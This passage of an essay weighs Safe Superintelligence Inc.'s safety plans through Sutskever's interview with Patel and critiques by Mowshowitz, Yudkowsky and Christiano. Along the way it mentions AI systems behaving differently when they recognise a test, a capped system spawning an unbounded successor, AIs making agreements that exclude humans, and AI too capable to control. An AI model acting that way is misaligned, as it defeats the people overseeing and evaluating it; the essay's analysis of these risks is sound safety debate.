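$$S(t) > K(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A laboratory can estimate *K* by giving its system difficult tasks, but *S* is much harder to estimate because it concerns systems more capable than any the laboratory has built.

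RESI, a nonprofit institute that works on mathematical foundations for AI safety, argues that tests are crucial for finding failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent. If a system gets through 10,000 independent trials without a disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 in a million uses. Even that estimate assumes the trials resemble real use, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

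Nuclear engineers run trials, but they also know how a reactor core overheats and can calculate how much cooling it needs. Nobody has a comparable theory of which goals a neural network will end up with. Continual learning, which interests SSI, makes the problem worse because a system that keeps learning on the job may change after it passes its tests.

In *AI #69*, Mowshowitz asked whether Sutskever had worked out what a safe superintelligence would look like, and answered, "So not really, no." He hoped Sutskever would figure it out along the way. He could find only an intention to treat safety as an engineering problem, not an account of how SSI would make its system safe. He thought it was good that the founders had nuclear safety in mind, but called this "far from a complete answer".

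He also quoted Yudkowsky, who challenged SSI to offer any alignment plan that he couldn't "shoot down in 120 seconds". Yudkowsky said earlier founders had announced their companies in almost the same words, though he was open to hearing something better. Mowshowitz quoted no reply from SSI. Two minutes is long enough to find out whether someone has a plan to discuss, though it is too short to judge a serious one, and a quick objection can be wrong.

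### An AI that cares about sentient life

Seventeen months later, Patel asked Sutskever how SSI planned to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever said that the whole industry had fixed on the idea of self-improving AI, and that it would be better to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel.

He thinks this may be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because he expects the AI to be sentient too. He argues that empathy emerges because people understand others using the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, since that is the most efficient way to do it. This empathy extends to some degree even to animals. A sentient AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way.

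This argument depends on the AI being sentient, which nobody knows how to verify. It also depends on understanding leading to caring, but a good swindler understands his victims' feelings without caring about them. Sutskever conceded that human empathy for animals may not be strong enough. People who feel that empathy still run slaughterhouses, so an AI with the same degree of empathy for humans would not be reassuring.

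Patel raised a different problem. There could eventually be quadrillions of AIs, in which case most sentient beings would be AIs and humans would be a very small fraction of what the system cared about. For example, if the energy that supports one person could support a thousand equally happy AIs, a system that cared about all of them equally would have a reason to replace the person. Mowshowitz had the same concern, and wrote in his December 2025 post on the interview that humans shouldn't expect to keep control, or to survive for long, unless the AIs care about them specifically.

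Sutskever admitted that his criterion might not be the best one, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to use when the time came. He warned that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even this goal single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". Mowshowitz agreed with the warning, and recognised it as Yudkowsky's old argument that no fixed goal anyone can name turns out well. He had explained part of the reasoning in *AI #69*. A goal may correlate with what people want only in familiar situations, and a powerful optimiser looking for the best possible outcome by that goal may end up in a very unfamiliar one.

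Sutskever suggested that the answer may be not to build an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Humans pursue a reward until they tire of it, then pursue another. Mowshowitz agreed that boredom pushes people to explore and that a mind without it would need some substitute. He didn't say whether an AI that got bored would be safer. Such an AI might lose interest in looking after people as easily as in a harmful project.

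### Whether better generalisation would help

SSI would still need a method for building an AI that cares about anyone. Evolution made people care about abstract things such as their social standing, but Sutskever finds it mysterious how. A desire for good-smelling food is easy to explain, because genes can connect a smell sensor to the brain's reward system, but there is no sensor for social standing, which the brain has to work out from many pieces of information.

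Sutskever had considered the idea that evolution marks a location in the brain and makes people care about whatever happens there. He rejected it because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. So human social feelings show that reliable high-level desires are possible, but not how to build them.

Patel wondered whether human emotions were an example of successful alignment, since they still guide people so long after they evolved. Mowshowitz called the record highly mixed, because emotions succeed in some ways and obviously fail in others at getting people to pass on their genes. He wrote that "we're doomed" if superintelligences are only about that well aligned.

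The closest thing to a method in the interview is SSI's research on generalisation. Sutskever said that a system's grasp of human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile, and asked whether both might be cases of unreliable generalisation. If so, the discovery he hopes will let AI learn as well as people do could also make AI easier to align. He said the question was "still unanswerable", and that SSI was an attempt to find out whether its ideas were right.

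This is the best argument for SSI's safety work, because it explains why the company would study safety and capabilities together. A system that generalised well would be less likely to misread an instruction in an unfamiliar situation. But it could understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else. Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very likely have the wrong goals. Better generalisation might only make it pursue those goals more competently. And if one discovery delivers both capability and safety, safety will arrive at the same time as the danger, rather than before it as SSI promised.

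### A cap on power

Sutskever told Patel that it would help a great deal if someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence. He was thinking of AIs that run on continent-sized computer clusters, and he hoped for some kind of restraint or agreement, but he wasn't sure how to do it. Mowshowitz didn't know either, and doubted that the idea was coherent. He added that if the AIs made an agreement among themselves, it would probably not include humans.

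The simplest cap would limit hardware, which inspectors can count. But a system's power also depends on how efficiently it uses that hardware, and SSI is looking for ways to make learning more efficient. A tenfold improvement would let a cluster of the permitted size do what had once required a cluster ten times as large.

Designers might instead limit a system's ambition, so that it stops once a result is good enough. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #69*, Yudkowsky criticised a version of this idea because such a system could get its good-enough result by building a second system that never stops. One reader of Mowshowitz's later post thought a limit was coherent because developers could align a superintelligence to do no more than teach and protect people, but they would have to solve alignment first.

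Sutskever also suggested making superintelligences narrow, with each company's system specialising in one area, such as litigation. Patel objected that a system able to learn any job would have no reason to stick to one. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that companies would specialise anyway, because each would have invested so much in its own field. Mowshowitz complained that Sutskever didn't explain why this would happen or why it would turn out well. Mowshowitz didn't separately address the idea of building narrow systems on purpose.

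A year after the interview, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI supported a kind of cap. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want the laboratories to agree on how intelligent their systems may become and to have safeguards ready before each increase. This is more definite than what Sutskever told Patel, but it still depends on someone being able to judge whether the safeguards will hold at the next level, which is the same problem as measuring *S*.

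### Showing people the AI

Sutskever's first answer to Patel's question about a plan was to release AI gradually and ahead of time. He said "the whole problem is the power" and compared imagining powerful AI to imagining old age. Young people can talk about being old and frail, but then they return to a life in which they aren't.

Mowshowitz called this defeatism. It implies that people can't plan for powerful AI until they have it, and by then it will probably be too late to steer what happens. He described it as "the plan of not having a plan other than incrementalism" and did not think it amounted to safe superintelligence.

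OpenAI's experience partly supports both men. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when the first results from a new way of training models to reason convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office, wondering how to alert everyone. The results clearly moved him, as Sutskever would predict. But his worry did not stop OpenAI from building the reasoning models, which three years later he calls a rapidly growing part of the economy.

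### Rivals agreeing on safety

Sutskever expects that as AI grows more powerful, all the laboratories will see roughly what they should do. He thinks they should find a way to talk to each other and make sure that the first real superintelligence is aligned and cares about sentient life, people, democracy, or some combination of these. When Patel pressed him, he said he mainly meant that their alignment strategies would converge.

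Mowshowitz found this shallow as an account of alignment, though he thought it captured an "admirably large percentage" of the overall strategy. He objected that Sutskever had described a shared goal, an aligned superintelligence, without saying how to reach it. Laboratories can share that goal without agreeing on a method, and sharing it wouldn't show that a workable method exists. He also wrote that the idea of people becoming more responsible as AI advances did not match what he had seen so far.

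That last objection looks somewhat weaker after 2026. In his essay, Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and Altman and Brockman have proposed their limits. But these are still proposals, and OpenAI has kept releasing more capable models.

The distinction between goals and methods has held up better. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving AI. Laboratories may therefore converge on a strategy that relies on people or AIs finding the answer later.

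### Merging with AI

If the first several superintelligences care about people, Sutskever expects things to go well for "quite some time", but not indefinitely. Governments and political systems change, so he also looked for an arrangement that could last. Everyone could have a personal AI that earns money for them and represents them in politics. It would send its owner a short report, and the owner would tell it to keep going. Sutskever thinks this would be precarious because the owner would no longer take part in anything.

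His answer, which he said he didn't like, is for people to become part AI through a much better version of Neuralink, Musk's brain implant. The person would then understand whatever the AI understood, and so would be fully involved in whatever it was doing.

Mowshowitz gave Sutskever "big points" for admitting that there are no known great solutions and for seeing that people would stop taking part. He expects people to hand more and more decisions to AIs, even if everything is voluntary and nothing goes wrong, because anyone who refuses will fall behind. He thinks the implant solves none of this, but he didn't explain why. One likely reason is that a person who understands every decision may still add nothing to it. If the human part only slows the system down, people who leave more to the machine will still have the same advantage.

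Despite these objections, Mowshowitz thought Sutskever understood many important points and was well ahead of most others because he recognized that he didn't know what to do.

### Two separate doubts

In a November 2024 conversation with The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said he doubted that SSI's direct route would reach superintelligence, and that he was also sceptical the result would be safe if it did. The first doubt makes it less likely that SSI will build a dangerous superintelligence, since it may not build one at all, but doesn't rule it out.

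Take some invented figures, which are neither man's estimates. If SSI has a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence, and a 20% chance that the result is safe if it gets there, then

$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02, \qquad P(\text{unsafe}) = 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08.$$

That makes a good outcome 2% likely and a bad one 8% likely. If SSI were half as likely to succeed, the figures would be 1% and 4%. Bad outcomes would still be four times as likely as good ones, and only a better safety method would change that ratio.

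The example leaves out what happens in the other 90% of cases. SSI's failure wouldn't stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and in *AI #195* Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue. The example also leaves out what other laboratories would have built in the 10% of cases in which SSI succeeds. SSI's success doubles the chance of a good outcome in those cases if the other laboratories' system would have had a 10% chance of being safe, but makes things much worse if that system would have had a 50% chance.

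The higher figure is roughly what Christiano's forecast implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if the laboratories go as fast as they can. The comparison is loose because that forecast covers more than the safety of a single system. Still, it shows that SSI needs a better chance of safety than its rivals, and good intentions don't establish that it has one.

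SSI might also come close to superintelligence, decide that it couldn't make the system safe, and stop. This possibility counts in Sutskever's favour, because stopping would be easier without customers. But not releasing the system may not be enough. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for humans to control, so SSI would have to stop before it finished building the system.

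### What secrecy protects

Sutskever has good safety reasons, as well as commercial ones, to keep his ideas about generalisation private. Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the laboratories would have to keep going even if they saw their own models going wrong. Mowshowitz similarly warned in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

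But the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether SSI is safer than its rivals. As of early December 2026, SSI does not appear to have published a safety paper or a safety policy. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether safety is ahead of capabilities at SSI, or how the company would know.

In August Globes wrote that Sutskever promises a language model "with a conscience", one that learns from dangers to its users and becomes more careful. Unnamed experts told the paper that it was not at all certain SSI had built a safer AI. They also thought its model should be safer if the company had solved continual learning, because earlier attempts to train models during use had sometimes weakened their safety restraints. Fixing that known problem wouldn't show that the model had the right goals to begin with.

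SSI could share some of its work without publishing all of it. It let Nvidia see some of its research before Nvidia invested, so it could show research to independent safety researchers under similar terms. It could also publish the tests a system must pass before the company scales it up, and what the company will do if the system fails, without revealing how it trains its systems.
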